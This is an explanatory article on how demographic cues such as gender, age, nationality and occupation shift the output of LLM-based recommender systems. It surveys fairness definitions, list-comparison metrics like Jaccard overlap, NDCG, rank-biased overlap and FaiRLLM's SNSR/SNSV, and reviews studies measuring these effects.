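# Bias amplification and demographic leakage in large language model recommender systems

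## LLM recommenders, demographic cues and the two kinds of fairness

A recommender system is software that picks the few items a person is likely to want, such as films, news, jobs, products or posts by strangers, from a catalogue too large for anyone to look through. For decades, engineers built these systems from records of what people watched, bought or clicked. More recently, they have also used large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chat assistants, which learn from huge amounts of text to continue a passage one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. An LLM recommender produces or reorders a list of recommended items from a text prompt.

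An LLM recommender's prompt can contain facts about the user, and the model's training text contains many assumptions about what women, pensioners or nurses like. The same viewing history can therefore produce different film recommendations if the prompt includes "I am a woman". Since 2023, researchers have studied how large this effect is, whom it hurts and what reduces it.

The conventional method, and the natural point of comparison for language model recommenders, is collaborative filtering. The system records what each person liked, finds people whose records resemble a given user's, and recommends things they liked that the user has not yet seen. *Serving the For You feed* (Willison, 2026) describes a simple example on the social network Bluesky, where one enthusiast uses a gaming PC in a living room to show about 72,000 people what else is being liked by those who like the same posts.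 Most commercial systems are more elaborate. According to *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), they give every user and item an ID and learn a string of numbers for each ID from past interactions, so that a simple calculation on two strings estimates how much the user will like the item. This method requires no information about a film's content, but it has little data to use when a film has no viewers yet or a user has no history. This "cold start" problem is one of the main reasons for bringing in language models.

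### Three uses of a language model

The easiest way to use an LLM as a recommender is to name some films the user enjoyed and ask for five more, which the model writes out as titles. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models for Generative Recommendation*, saw this as a way to avoid much of the usual multi-stage process. A large platform normally uses fast filters to cut millions of items to a few hundred, then scores those with a slower model. A generative model skips the scoring and writes an item's identifier token by token. With 1,000 possible tokens and identifiers ten tokens long, there are 10<sup>30</sup> possible identifiers, but the model has to weigh only 1,000 options at each step. However, a model that writes titles freely may invent a film or name one the platform does not carry.

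Reordering avoids this. An ordinary recommender system first retrieves a pool of candidate items, and the LLM then ranks them using the user's history. *Decision-Oriented Recommendation Reranking* (2026) separates pointwise ranking, where the model judges each candidate alone, from listwise ranking, where it considers many together. Reordering also suits experiments, because researchers know exactly which items were in the pool and can compare them with the ones the model ranked highest.

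Developers can also fine-tune a model by continuing its training on a platform's interaction records, rewritten as text. *The Case Against Generation for Retrieval* (2026) gives the examples of P5, a 2022 system that put several recommendation tasks into one text-in, text-out format, and TALLRec, a 2023 system that tuned an existing LLM on recommendation data. Fine-tuning overlaps with the other two uses because a fine-tuned model still has to write titles or rank a pool of items.

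Goksu, Yilmaz and Oguducu (2026), in *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter*, fine-tuned an LLM on MovieLens-1M, a public collection of a million film ratings whose users also gave their gender, age and occupation. As the model writes a title, the software blocks every next token that does not lead towards a title in the catalogue. This removed invented films entirely and produced complete ten-item lists every time. The constraint does not by itself improve relevance or fairness, as the researchers point out, but it prevents malformed output from distorting a comparison between two lists.

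Wang and colleagues use the term "LLM-enhanced recommenders" for systems in which the language model only prepares material, for instance by turning item descriptions into numbers, and a conventional system chooses what to recommend.

### Where the public already meets them

Anyone who asks a chat assistant to recommend a film, a book or a doctor is using the first of these methods, even if the company behind the assistant doesn't consider it a recommender. Wang and colleagues list other commercial systems, including Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus, OneRec at the video platform Kuaishou, and HLLM at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) lists X, Bluesky and Instagram among the social networks also moving towards LLM recommenders. Instagram now lets users edit the topics behind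 their recommendations.

X ranks the posts in its default "For You" feed with a model based on xAI's Grok, according to the notes to its May code release (X, 2026). The model takes a user's record of engagement and the candidate posts, and estimates for each post the probability of a like, a reply, a repost, a block and so on. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, which is negative for blocks, mutes and reports, and adds the results. The architecture comes from a language model, but the input is mostly a behavioural record rather than a written request, so the system is closer to collaborative filtering than to a chatbot. How the live version behaves is harder to know. In *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Leibniz-HBI objected to an earlier release in January 2026 because it included neither the training data nor the model in service. X added a pre-trained model in May, but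 only a miniature one. The system also keeps changing. In October X's owner, Elon Musk, said that new models would better predict viewing time and completed reading, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026).

Bluesky took a different approach with Attie, a separate and optional app. Users describe the posts they want and a coding agent builds the feed, Jay Graber of Bluesky explains on The Liquid Frontier. The agent runs on Anthropic's Claude, The Next Web (2026) reported at the launch in March. One sample request is for electronic music from people in the user's network. By October Bluesky was extending the tool beyond building feeds, according to heise online's *Bluesky bohrt KI-Tool „Attie“ auf* (2026). Attie takes free text, so a user could begin a request with "I am a nurse".

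### What one added sentence can change

Take this request:

> I have watched Alien, Heat, The Fugitive and Speed, and I liked all four. Recommend five films I have not seen.

Now the same request with one sentence in front:

> I am a woman. I have watched Alien, Heat, The Fugitive and Speed, and I liked all four. Recommend five films I have not seen.

> I am 65. I liked Alien, Heat, The Fugitive and Speed. Recommend five films I have not seen.

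> I am a nurse. I have watched Alien, Heat, The Fugitive and Speed, and I liked all four. Recommend five films I have not seen.

The original request is a neutral prompt. Each of the others adds a demographic cue, which is anything that states or suggests a sensitive attribute. A sensitive attribute is a personal characteristic, such as gender, age, race or occupation, on which unequal treatment is a concern. "I am a woman" is a stated cue, and a first name or a pronoun would be an indirect one.

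A conventional recommender with no field for gender treats these four requests identically. It holds the user's four film IDs, has no column for the sentence, and produces exactly the same scores each time. It can still reproduce gendered patterns, because viewing histories may differ between men and women on average, but it cannot respond to the sentence itself. An LLM receives the whole prompt as one sequence of tokens and computes the probability of each token it writes from everything before it, including the words "I am a woman". Its architecture does not separate the part of the prompt about taste from the part about identity. If the training text linked women with certain films more often than others, those titles can become more probable.

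Goksu and colleagues write the comparison down compactly. A function turns the user's history $H$ and an optional descriptor $d$ into a prompt, and the model turns the prompt into a list:

$$x = \phi(H; d), \qquad \hat{y} = f(x; \xi)$$

In the neutral prompt, $d$ is empty. The term $\xi$ stands for the randomness in how a model picks its words. Many models give a slightly different list each time they get the same prompt. When $H$ is fixed and only $d$ changes, any difference beyond that ordinary variation comes from the descriptor.

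In real use, users may never state their demographic details. A platform can paste profile data into the prompt, and a model may pick up on a name, an occupation or a style of writing, as Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems*. A 65-year-old may prefer a list that takes age into account, so Goksu and colleagues treat changes in recommendations caused by demographic cues as signals worth investigating rather than as proof of discrimination.

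### What "fair" can mean

User-side fairness concerns whether the system treats the people who receive recommendations alike across demographic groups. A job recommender that shows women lower-paid vacancies than equally qualified men is unfair in this sense.

Item-side fairness concerns whether items, and whoever is behind them, get a fair share of the recommendations. In the experiment by Pagan and colleagues, GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose 10 posts out of 100, seeing only the text. For all three models, the share of Black authors was 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points lower among the chosen posts than among the rest. A system that serves its users well can still treat authors unfairly, and Ma and colleagues warn that better personalisation for users can even widen the gaps in exposure among items.

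Researchers test fairness to users in two ways, and much of the disagreement in this literature comes from mixing them up. Counterfactual fairness requires that a user's list stay the same if only the sensitive attribute were different. A request for five films passes this test if it returns the same titles whether the user writes "I am a woman" or "I am a man". Group fairness requires equal average results across groups, for example that women and men like the same proportion of the films recommended to them.

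A recommender can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose a recommender gives nurses and engineers with identical histories quite different films, and both groups are equally happy with the result. It satisfies group fairness but fails the counterfactual test. Now suppose a recommender ignores gender, but its designers tuned it on the histories of mostly male users, so it predicts women's tastes badly. Changing the word "woman" to "man" doesn't change its recommendations, so it passes the counterfactual test, but it fails group fairness because women get worse recommendations.

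Bias amplification occurs when recommendations are more skewed than the data or candidate pool they came from. If men directed 60% of the films in a pool and 80% of the films in the resulting list, the recommender has amplified the imbalance. If men directed 60% of the films in both, it has only reproduced the imbalance. Measuring amplification therefore requires a baseline, which is difficult to establish when a model generates titles freely because there is no candidate pool to count.

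Demographic leakage occurs when information about a user's sensitive attribute reaches the model's internal state, the recommendation list or a reader of the list, although the task does not need it. For example, if someone can guess that a user is a woman from the five recommended films alone, the list has leaked her gender. Researchers look for leakage inside the model with probes, small classifiers trained to predict an attribute from the model's internal state.

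"Leakage" also has an older, unrelated meaning in machine learning, where it refers to test examples ending up in the training data. A model that has already seen the ratings in a film benchmark will score well on it for that reason. This makes the score an unreliable measure of accuracy, but it does not reveal any user's gender or age.

### Two measures: list overlap and NDCG

Suppose the film request above produced these lists. They are invented, to make the arithmetic concrete.

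| Position | Neutral prompt | With "I am a woman" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Die Hard | Terminator 2 |
| 2 | Terminator 2 | Aliens |
| 3 | Collateral | Thelma & Louise |
| 4 | Aliens | Seven |
| 5 | Seven | The Silence of the Lambs |

List overlap, which many papers call Jaccard similarity, is the number of items two lists share, divided by the number of different items in both together:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

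The lists contain seven different films and share three of them (Terminator 2, Aliens and Seven), so their overlap is 3/7, or about 0.43. Scores run from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. People often expect 3/5, or 0.6, and so read overlap scores as worse than they are. Two widely used scores, SNSR and SNSV, measure how much this kind of similarity to the neutral list varies across groups. SNSR is the range and SNSV is the standard deviation.

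Overlap ignores order, and it ignores whether the user would enjoy any of the films. NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain) covers both. It is an accuracy score from 0 to 1 for a ranked list, and it gives more credit when the right items are near the top. Each position $i$ earns a credit of $1/\log_2(i+1)$ if the film there is one the user liked and nothing otherwise. The sum is the list's DCG, and dividing it by the sum for the best possible ordering (IDCG) gives the score:

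$$\mathrm{DCG} = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \frac{rel_i}{\log_2(i+1)}, \qquad \mathrm{NDCG} = \frac{\mathrm{DCG}}{\mathrm{IDCG}}$$

Here $rel_i$ is 1 for a liked film and 0 for any other. The credits for positions one to five are 1, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43 and 0.39. Suppose the experimenters had hidden two films the user liked, Terminator 2 and Seven, from the user's record. The best ordering puts them first and second, for a total of 1.63. The neutral list has them second and fifth, for a total of 1.02 and an NDCG of 1.02/1.63, or 0.62. The list with the cue has them first and fourth, for a total of 1.43 and an NDCG of 0.88.

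In this example, the cue replaced two of the five films and gave the user a better list. Overlap alone would have shown only that the list changed. But NDCG requires a record of what a real person liked, and a study with invented users has no such record.

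## How a stated gender, age or occupation changes the recommendations

### From training text to a place on the list

Saying "I am a woman" can change a model's film recommendations only if the model already links women with some films more than others. It acquires such links in pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. If reviews, forum posts and gift guides mention women near romantic comedies more often than chance would produce, a model that predicts such text well has to reproduce the pattern, even if nobody writes a rule for it.

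Researchers measure this kind of company between words with pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b) = \log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Association scores divide how often two words occur together by how often they would if they were unrelated. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) computed these scores from the training text of two open models, OLMo 2 and Pythia. They compared the scores with the models' preferences between paired sentences, such as one describing Italy as full of lazy people and another describing it as full of diligent people. Untrained models showed no relation between the two. From training step 2,000 onwards, the models preferred the stereotype more strongly where the training text favoured it. In the smallest OLMo 2, the preference for stereotypes rose most steeply in the first 7% of pre-training. It changed little during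 post-training, when developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. This is a correlation measured on sentences, so it supports the idea that models pick up stereotypes from their training text but does not demonstrate this for recommendations.

Language models also associate occupations with gender. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) prompted the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, at four points in its training, to write short life stories of people in 15 occupations without specifying their gender. Each stage of post-training made a female character more likely, and by the last stage the odds were 3.14 times those of the base model. Stereotypes about particular occupations persisted, so developers can evidently change a model's default gender substantially without removing the differences between occupations.

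A small piece of direct evidence for films comes from *Improving Recommendation Fairness without Sensitive Attributes Using Multi-Persona LLMs* (2025), in which a model guessed users' gender from their viewing histories. It guessed "female" for one user on the grounds that the genres in the list "often appeal to women". A recommender uses the same association to go from gender to films.

The association affects the answer through the probability of each title. If a title $i$ consists of tokens $t_1$ to $t_n$ and $x$ is the whole prompt, then

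$$P(i \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} P(t_k \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{k-1})$$

The stated gender, age or occupation is part of $x$, so the probability of every token in a recommended title is conditioned on it. It usually has the most effect on the first token or two, because once the model has generated "Thelma", the rest of "Thelma & Louise" is almost certain.

Small changes in these probabilities can change which titles the model recommends. Suppose that, for the film request described earlier, the model always picks the most probable title and gives Die Hard 0.22 and Terminator 2 0.20. A cue that moves them to 0.18 and 0.21 puts Terminator 2 first. A film that rises from seventh most likely to fourth enters a five-film list, but one that rises from thirtieth to tenth does not. Each title also becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next, so one early change can lead to others.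 When the model reorders a fixed pool, the same thing happens among the titles in the pool.

### Why a short history should make the cue matter more

An ideal forecaster would combine the history $H$ and the descriptor $d$ by Bayes' rule. For a title $i$ that the user might like,

$$P(i \mid H, d) = P(i \mid H) \times \frac{P(d \mid i, H)}{P(d \mid H)}$$

The fraction compares how common the description is among people with this history who like the title with how common it is among everyone with this history. As an invented example, suppose half of all users are women, as are 75% of those who like Thelma & Louise. With no history, the fraction is 1.5, which is a large effect. Suppose instead that the history contains 25 films that reveal a taste for road movies with female leads, and that women make up 70% of people with that history and 72% of those among them who like Thelma & Louise.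 The fraction falls to 1.03, because the history already provides nearly all the information that gender could add to the forecast for this film.

An LLM may not work this way, so the prediction needs testing. It was never trained to discount a cue that the history makes redundant, and a phrase like "I am a woman" may keep influencing the recommendations however many films are listed beside it.

### Twenty picks for a stranger

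Andre, Dyer and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Potential Biases in LLM-Based Recommender Systems in the Cold Start Setting*, tested recommendations without any user history. Prompts in the 2023 benchmark FaiRLLM, by contrast, name a favourite artist or director, which already reveals a good deal about the user's taste. Andre's team gave each model 500 items and asked it to pick and rank 20 for a user described by one fact, such as "a girl" or "a German", or by none. The items were highly rated films, acclaimed songs from the 1970s to the 2010s, or universities from a world ranking. The team ran each request five times on Google's Gemma 3, with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters, and on Meta's Llama 3.2, with 3 billion.

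With the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, the lists for a described user and the neutral user had an average overlap of about 0.45 across all attributes, for both films and universities. For two lists of 20, that means roughly 12 items in common. Song lists changed less, with an overlap of 0.73, or about 17 items in common. Llama's song lists diverged more, but it sometimes repeated the same song, which inflates the difference, so Andre and colleagues used Gemma for the rest of their tests. They did not report how much two neutral lists differ from each other, so some unknown part of the gap is ordinary variation.

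On films and songs, the 4-billion-parameter model diverged least, and both the 1-billion and 12-billion models diverged more. The researchers attributed the smaller model's greater divergence to its difficulty with the task. The larger model apparently diverged more because it responded more strongly to the stated attribute.

Given a neutral prompt, with no information about the user, the 12-billion-parameter model filled 91.3% of its film list with Western productions. The share was similar for "a German" (91.3%) and "a British" user (89.3%), but fell to 48.0% for "a Chinese" user and 22.0% for "a Japanese" user. "An African" user got 96.0%, which Andre and colleagues call anomalous. They don't report what share of the 500 candidate films was Western, so it is unclear whether the model amplified an imbalance in the pool. But the neutral list resembles the one the model gives a Westerner,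 so measuring how far a list departs from neutral partly measures how far it departs from that Western default.

### One sentence beside twenty-five films

*Measuring and Mitigating Identity-Cue Preference Drift in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (Gan and Dong, 2026) tested users who already had a solid record. It took up to 600 users each from MovieLens 1M and from Last.fm 1K, a set of music listening logs, and put 25 items that each user had liked into the prompt. One version of the prompt contained only this history, and another added a single true sentence, such as "The user's profile: gender is female." The models were GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the open Qwen3-8B. This appears to be the only published test on models released in 2026 that isolates the effect of a stated gender or age on recommendations.

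Their design has a control that the cold-start benchmark lacks. LLMs often change their answers when somebody rewords a question, so Gan and Dong also reworded the instruction in three ways without mentioning identity. They then measured how far each list moved from the history-only one, using rank-biased overlap, which compares the top one, top two, top three and so on, and gives more weight to the top:

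$$\mathrm{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{K} A_d\,p^{d-1} + A_K\,p^{K}, \qquad \mathrm{Drift} = 1 - \mathrm{RBO}$$

$A_d$ is the fraction of the first $d$ items that the two lists have in common, $K$ is 20 and $p$ is 0.9. Identical lists have a drift of 0.

Drift does not capture the direction of a change, so a second measure, SliceShift, tracks whether the list moved toward items that are more popular in the user's group than among all users. For each item, Gan and Dong subtracted its popularity among all users from its popularity within the group, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A film at 0.55 among women and 0.45 overall scores +0.10 for women. SliceShift is the average score of the list with the cue minus the average score of the list without it.

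| Data and model | Drift from rewording | Drift from the cue | Difference | SliceShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.495 | 0.571 | 0.076 | 0.060 |
| Films, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.464 | 0.526 | 0.062 | 0.055 |
| Films, Qwen3-8B | 0.452 | 0.522 | 0.070 | 0.058 |
| Songs, GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.611 | 0.638 | 0.027 | 0.068 |
| Songs, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.583 | 0.616 | 0.033 | 0.061 |
| Songs, Qwen3-8B | 0.576 | 0.624 | 0.049 | 0.065 |

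The identity cue changed the list more than rewording did in all six settings, but the excess was only 4% to 13% of the total drift. GPT-5.6 Terra's song lists drifted by 0.64 with the cue and by 0.61 with a harmless rewording. Without the rewording comparison, a reader might have attributed the full 0.64 to identity.

SliceShift was positive everywhere, so the new titles leaned towards what the user's own group liked more than other people did. A value of 0.06 would result if 12 of 20 titles were replaced by titles that each scored 0.10 higher for the group. The effect is not limited to small models, since GPT-5.6 Terra showed the largest excess drift of the three models on films.

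Gan and Dong report averages without confidence intervals, and they give no SliceShift for the reworded prompts, which would have shown how much of the lean arises without any cue. They also average over three kinds of cue (gender, age, and both together), so readers can't tell which films moved for women or which songs moved for older listeners.

Together with the cold-start results, this loosely fits the prediction. One fact replaced about 8 of the 20 films in Gemma's lists when there was no history, but added only a little to ordinary variation when there were 25 items of history. However, the two studies used different models, measures and controls, and neither varied the length of the history while holding the rest fixed.

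### Which details weaken the cue

Andre and colleagues came closer to a direct test. They added "action movie fan" to each user's description and ran the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on films again. The lists moved closer to the neutral list for most attributes, and the change was especially large for "girl". However, the test favours this result, because boys' and girls' lists had differed most on action films, and any request for action films sharply narrows the choice, whoever makes it.

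The best evidence comes from a related task. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.2, to act as school counsellors and rate students on scales from 1 to 4. It collected 243,000 answers, varying both the student's label (such as "low-income" or "Asian female") and how detailed the description was. A label moved the rating by 0.19 on average when the description was vague, such as "hardworking and engaged", and by 0.07 when it gave concrete figures such as a grade average and an attendance rate. Social class labels had the largest effect. When the models were given only the label, "low-income" students scored 0.59 below an unlabelled student in graduation planning, and "affluent" students scored 0.39 above.

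DeepSeek Reasoner and GPT-5.2 were exceptions to this rule. DeepSeek Reasoner still showed a large effect (0.29) with concrete figures, and GPT-5.2 showed hardly any effect at any level of detail. The study covers race combined with gender, class and immigration, but not age or occupation.

Adding details about a person does not always reduce bias in recommendations, and can increase it. In *Unveiling and Mitigating Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2024, since revised), Das and Sakib asked for 25 films, songs or books for invented people such as "a 40-year-old female chef". They mostly used GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, both now old. In a second round, they added that the person grew up rich or poor, was introverted or extroverted, and lived in the country or the city. For jazz, the split between 60-year-olds and 20-year-olds widened from 60:40 to 80:20. For biographies, the split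 between comedians and writers narrowed from 92:8 to 79:21. Thrillers had gone mostly to men in the first round, but went more to women in the second.

Das and Sakib conclude that context generally reduces fairness, but their main comparison doesn't support this. For example, the gap in biographies is 0.10 between actors and dancers and 0.69 between affluent actors and impoverished dancers, on a scale where 0 means equal treatment, but the second pair differs in wealth as well as job. The added details also shifted the lists by themselves. Extroverts and city dwellers got more hip-hop, country people got more country music, and rich people got more science fiction films while poor people got more dramas. A childhood in poverty is weak evidence of which films someone enjoys. In the Bayes calculation, it is another descriptor that adds almost nothing to the history, which may be why its effect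 is so different from that of "action movie fan" or a grade average.

### Gender: fewer action films for women, more romance

Films show the clearest pattern. In the cold-start benchmark, the 4-billion Gemma model's lists contained these shares of action films:

| Description of the user | Action films |
|---|---|
| None | 35.0% |
| "a boy" | 40.5% |
| "a male" | 32.0% |
| "a girl" | 14.8% |
| "a female" | 18.0% |

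Stating a female gender changed the recommendations more than stating a male one. Compared with the neutral user, "a girl" got about four fewer action films out of 20, while "a boy" got one more and "a male" slightly fewer. The neutral user's list was very close to a man's, just as the larger model's list for a neutral user was very close to a Westerner's. Gauthier Roy, one of the researchers, reports a larger gap for the 12-billion-parameter model on a project page, *Ethical AI Recommendations*, where "a boy" got over 60% action films and "a girl" got none.

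Das and Sakib found that 65% of the romantic films GPT-3.5 recommended went to women, while men got more thrillers and science fiction. The romance gap varied widely with the occupation given in the same prompt, with women's share rising to 88% among students and the gap vanishing among dancers. Fiction books went almost equally to men and women overall, but 74% went to men among fashion models and 79% to women among podcasters. Such reversals could come from real associations or from noise, and the researchers don't report how much the ratios vary from run to run. They also used GPT to assign the genres. Their only result from a recent model, a chart of GPT-5.2's film lists for a man and a woman, can't isolate the effect of gender because the two people also differ in age and occupation.

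The findings are different for travel. *Destination (Un)Known* (2025), by Andreev, Kosmas and colleagues, tested ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 with 216 traveller profiles that combined eight home countries, three ages, three genders and three interests (beaches, heritage and wildlife). For each profile, each model received three successive requests for five destinations, which produced 6,480 recommendations in all. The first request began with a statement such as "I am a 25-year-old female from Japan" and asked for five destinations with reasons.

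To compare groups, Andreev and colleagues computed the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence between the shares $p_c$ and $q_c$ of recommendations that each country received from two groups:

$$D = \sum_c (p_c - q_c)\,\ln\frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

The measure of difference between two groups' recommendations is 0 when both get the same mix of countries, and it has no upper limit. Between women and men it was 1.26 for ChatGPT and 1.47 for DeepSeek. It was higher between women and non-binary travellers (4.87 for ChatGPT and 8.77 for DeepSeek) and between men and non-binary travellers (3.96 for ChatGPT and 5.90 for DeepSeek).

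The measure rises sharply when a country appears in one group's lists but never in the other's, which happens easily in small samples. The team ran each request once and included no traveller without a stated gender, so they had no direct estimate of that noise. The gap between women and men gives a rough estimate, because all three genders had the same number of profiles. Even if that gap were all noise, the gap for non-binary travellers would be three to six times as large. Both models more often pointed non-binary travellers to countries that score well on an index of public acceptance of LGBTI people, such as the Netherlands, Iceland and Spain. The correlation is modest (0.37 for ChatGPT and 0.42 for DeepSeek), and many travellers would welcome such a shift.

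### Age: older music for older listeners, other countries for older travellers

Das and Sakib found that GPT-3.5 recommended more hip-hop to younger people and more blues and jazz to older people. A simple classifier using only the number of hip-hop songs recommended to a person could tell a 20-year-old from a 60-year-old 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

In the travel audit, recommendations differed more by age than between women and men. The divergence between 25-year-olds and 65-year-olds was 3.40 for ChatGPT and 2.97 for DeepSeek, more than twice the female–male figure for each model. Neighbouring age groups were closer together, as expected if age had a real effect. Andreev and colleagues do not list the destinations that rose or fell with age, so it is unclear whether older travellers were recommended different kinds of destination or different places of the same kind.

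### Occupation: strong contrasts, thin evidence

The most striking results concern occupation. GPT-3.5 recommended more fiction to writers and more biographies to comedians, perhaps, Das and Sakib suggest, because comedians use biographies as material for their acts. Their classifier distinguished comedians from writers with 100% accuracy using only the number of biographies. It distinguished writers from entrepreneurs with 95% accuracy using historical fiction, and writers from comedians with 91% accuracy using fiction. Its accuracy was lower, at 75%, when it used romantic films to distinguish women from men.

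Das and Sakib's results don't establish that occupation changes recommendations more than gender does. They chose at least some of these contrasts after seeing in their charts where the groups differed, so the accuracies describe some of the widest gaps they found. They also tested occupation with books and gender with films. Writers and comedians are unusual jobs to test because both have an obvious professional interest in particular kinds of book, so the results don't show how stating another job, such as nurse, would change film recommendations.

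Other studies add little about occupation. *FairEval* (2025) included it among the attributes it tested on ChatGPT 4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, for films and music, but its scores, SNSR and SNSV, measure how unevenly the lists changed across jobs, not which titles changed. Andre and colleagues tested the occupation of the user's parent, and reported only that the lists moved closer to neutral when the user was described as an action film fan. Gan and Dong tested only gender and age, although the MovieLens data they used also records occupation. No published test on a model released in 2026 appears to cover a stated occupation.

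## Measuring the effect by comparing lists with and without the cue

Nearly all the figures in the previous section come from asking a model for recommendations with and without a demographic cue and measuring how much the two lists differ. *Is ChatGPT Fair for Recommendation?* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2023) standardized this comparison in a benchmark called FaiRLLM. Older fairness tests needed a predicted score for each item or a fixed set of candidates, which a chatbot that writes titles freely doesn't provide. Many later researchers have reused FaiRLLM's prompts or scores, including its two main scores, which are easy to misread.

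### The FaiRLLM method in four steps

1. Ask for a neutral list. The user says they are a fan of a named singer or director and requests $K$ titles.
2. Repeat the request with one value of a sensitive attribute inserted, so that "a fan" becomes "a female fan", then "a male fan", and so on for every value.
3. Score how close each of these lists is to the neutral list.
4. Average the scores for each value over all the singers or directors, and compare the averages.

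Write $R_m$ for the neutral list in request $m$, $R_m^a$ for the list with attribute value $a$, and $M$ for the number of requests. The average closeness for a value is

$$\overline{Sim}(a) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} Sim(R_m^a, R_m)$$

Two scores then measure how much this average differs across the set $A$ of values:

$$\mathrm{SNSR} = \max_{a \in A}\overline{Sim}(a) - \min_{a \in A}\overline{Sim}(a)$$

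$$\mathrm{SNSV} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\Big(\overline{Sim}(a) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a' \in A}\overline{Sim}(a')\Big)^2}$$

The names stand for sensitive-to-neutral similarity range and sensitive-to-neutral similarity variance, although the second formula is a standard deviation. Higher values mean more unfairness.

Under this definition, a model is fair to women and men if adding "female" changes the list exactly as much as adding "male" does. The two lists can still differ from each other, which counterfactual fairness would not allow. The definition also doesn't measure whether the two groups like their recommendations equally, which group fairness requires. Zhang and colleagues classify their definition as a form of group fairness but acknowledge this difference.

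### Three ways to score closeness

The simplest score is list overlap, which ignores order. Zhang and colleagues added two scores that use it, both adapted from earlier work on search and ranking. For a single request, SERP\* is

$$\mathrm{SERP}^* = \sum_{v \in R^a} \frac{\mathbb{1}(v \in R)\,(K - r^a_v + 1)}{K(K+1)/2}$$

Here $r^a_v$ is the position of title $v$ in the list with the cue, and $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Each title that also appears in the neutral list gets between $K$ points for first place and 1 point for last, and the denominator is the maximum total. Swapping two shared titles doesn't change the score.

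PRAG\* looks at pairs of titles:

$$\mathrm{PRAG}^* = \sum_{\substack{v_1, v_2 \in R^a \\ v_1 \neq v_2}} \frac{\mathbb{1}(v_1 \in R)\;\mathbb{1}(r_{v_1} < r_{v_2})\;\mathbb{1}(r^a_{v_1} < r^a_{v_2})}{K(K-1)/2}$$

A pair counts if its higher-placed title is in the neutral list and the two titles come in the same order in both lists. A title missing from the neutral list gets an infinite rank there, which places it after every title in that list.

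Suppose the neutral list is A B C D E, the list for "female" is A B C F G and the list for "male" is A B C D F.

| Score | "female" list | "male" list | SNSR | SNSV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List overlap | 3/7 = 0.43 | 4/6 = 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| SERP\* | 12/15 = 0.80 | 14/15 = 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| PRAG\* | 9/10 = 0.90 | 10/10 = 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

For SERP\*, the female list scores 12 out of 15, with 5 points for A, 4 for B and 3 for C. The male list scores 14 because it also gets 2 points for D. For PRAG\*, each list has ten pairs. The female list loses only the pair F and G, because F isn't in the neutral list. The male list gets a perfect score even though F has replaced E, because F's neutral rank is infinite and last place therefore counts as its correct position.

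PRAG\* therefore drops very little when only the bottom of a list changes. If a cue replaced the last five titles in a list of 20, only the ten pairs among those five would fail, and the score would still be 180/190, or 0.95. The same two lists produce an SNSR of 0.24 or 0.10 depending on the closeness score, so an SNSR means little without the name of the score used to compute it. With only two groups, SNSV is always half of SNSR and adds no information.

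### ChatGPT in 2023

Zhang and colleagues ran the test on ChatGPT with 500 popular singers and 500 directors, asking for 20 titles each time. They covered eight attributes and set the model to choose its most probable words so that the results would be reproducible. For each attribute, the table gives the lowest and highest average overlap with the neutral list among the attribute's values, and the gap between them, the SNSR.

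| Attribute | Films: overlap | Films: gap | Music: overlap | Music: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.38–0.57 | 0.193 | 0.74–0.79 | 0.048 |
| Race | 0.33–0.49 | 0.166 | 0.74–0.75 | 0.017 |
| Continent | 0.43–0.57 | 0.139 | 0.74–0.79 | 0.049 |
| Gender | 0.46–0.55 | 0.087 | 0.76–0.78 | 0.018 |
| Religion | 0.34–0.41 | 0.065 | 0.65–0.71 | 0.055 |
| Occupation | 0.46–0.51 | 0.052 | 0.76–0.80 | 0.041 |
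| Age | 0.51–0.54 | 0.029 | 0.77–0.79 | 0.014 |
| Physique | 0.53–0.54 | 0.008 | 0.80–0.80 | 0.003 |

On PRAG\*, race had the largest gap for films (0.219) and religion the largest for music (0.071). The film gaps were 0.093 for gender, 0.058 for occupation and 0.010 for age. The published SERP\* figures are comparable only with one another, because none exceeds 0.255 and the printed formula can't produce values that low for lists this similar. Under that formula, two lists of 20 that share 18 titles would score at least 0.81.

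The gaps persisted when Zhang and colleagues shortened the lists, but they gave no margins of error, and some of the music gaps are small enough to be chance. If overlap varies by about 0.2 from one singer to the next, an average over 500 singers is uncertain by about 0.009, and the averages for seven groups that the model treated identically would still span roughly 0.02. Scores for the same singer probably rise and fall together across groups, which would make this range smaller. The film gaps for country, race and continent are far too large to be chance.

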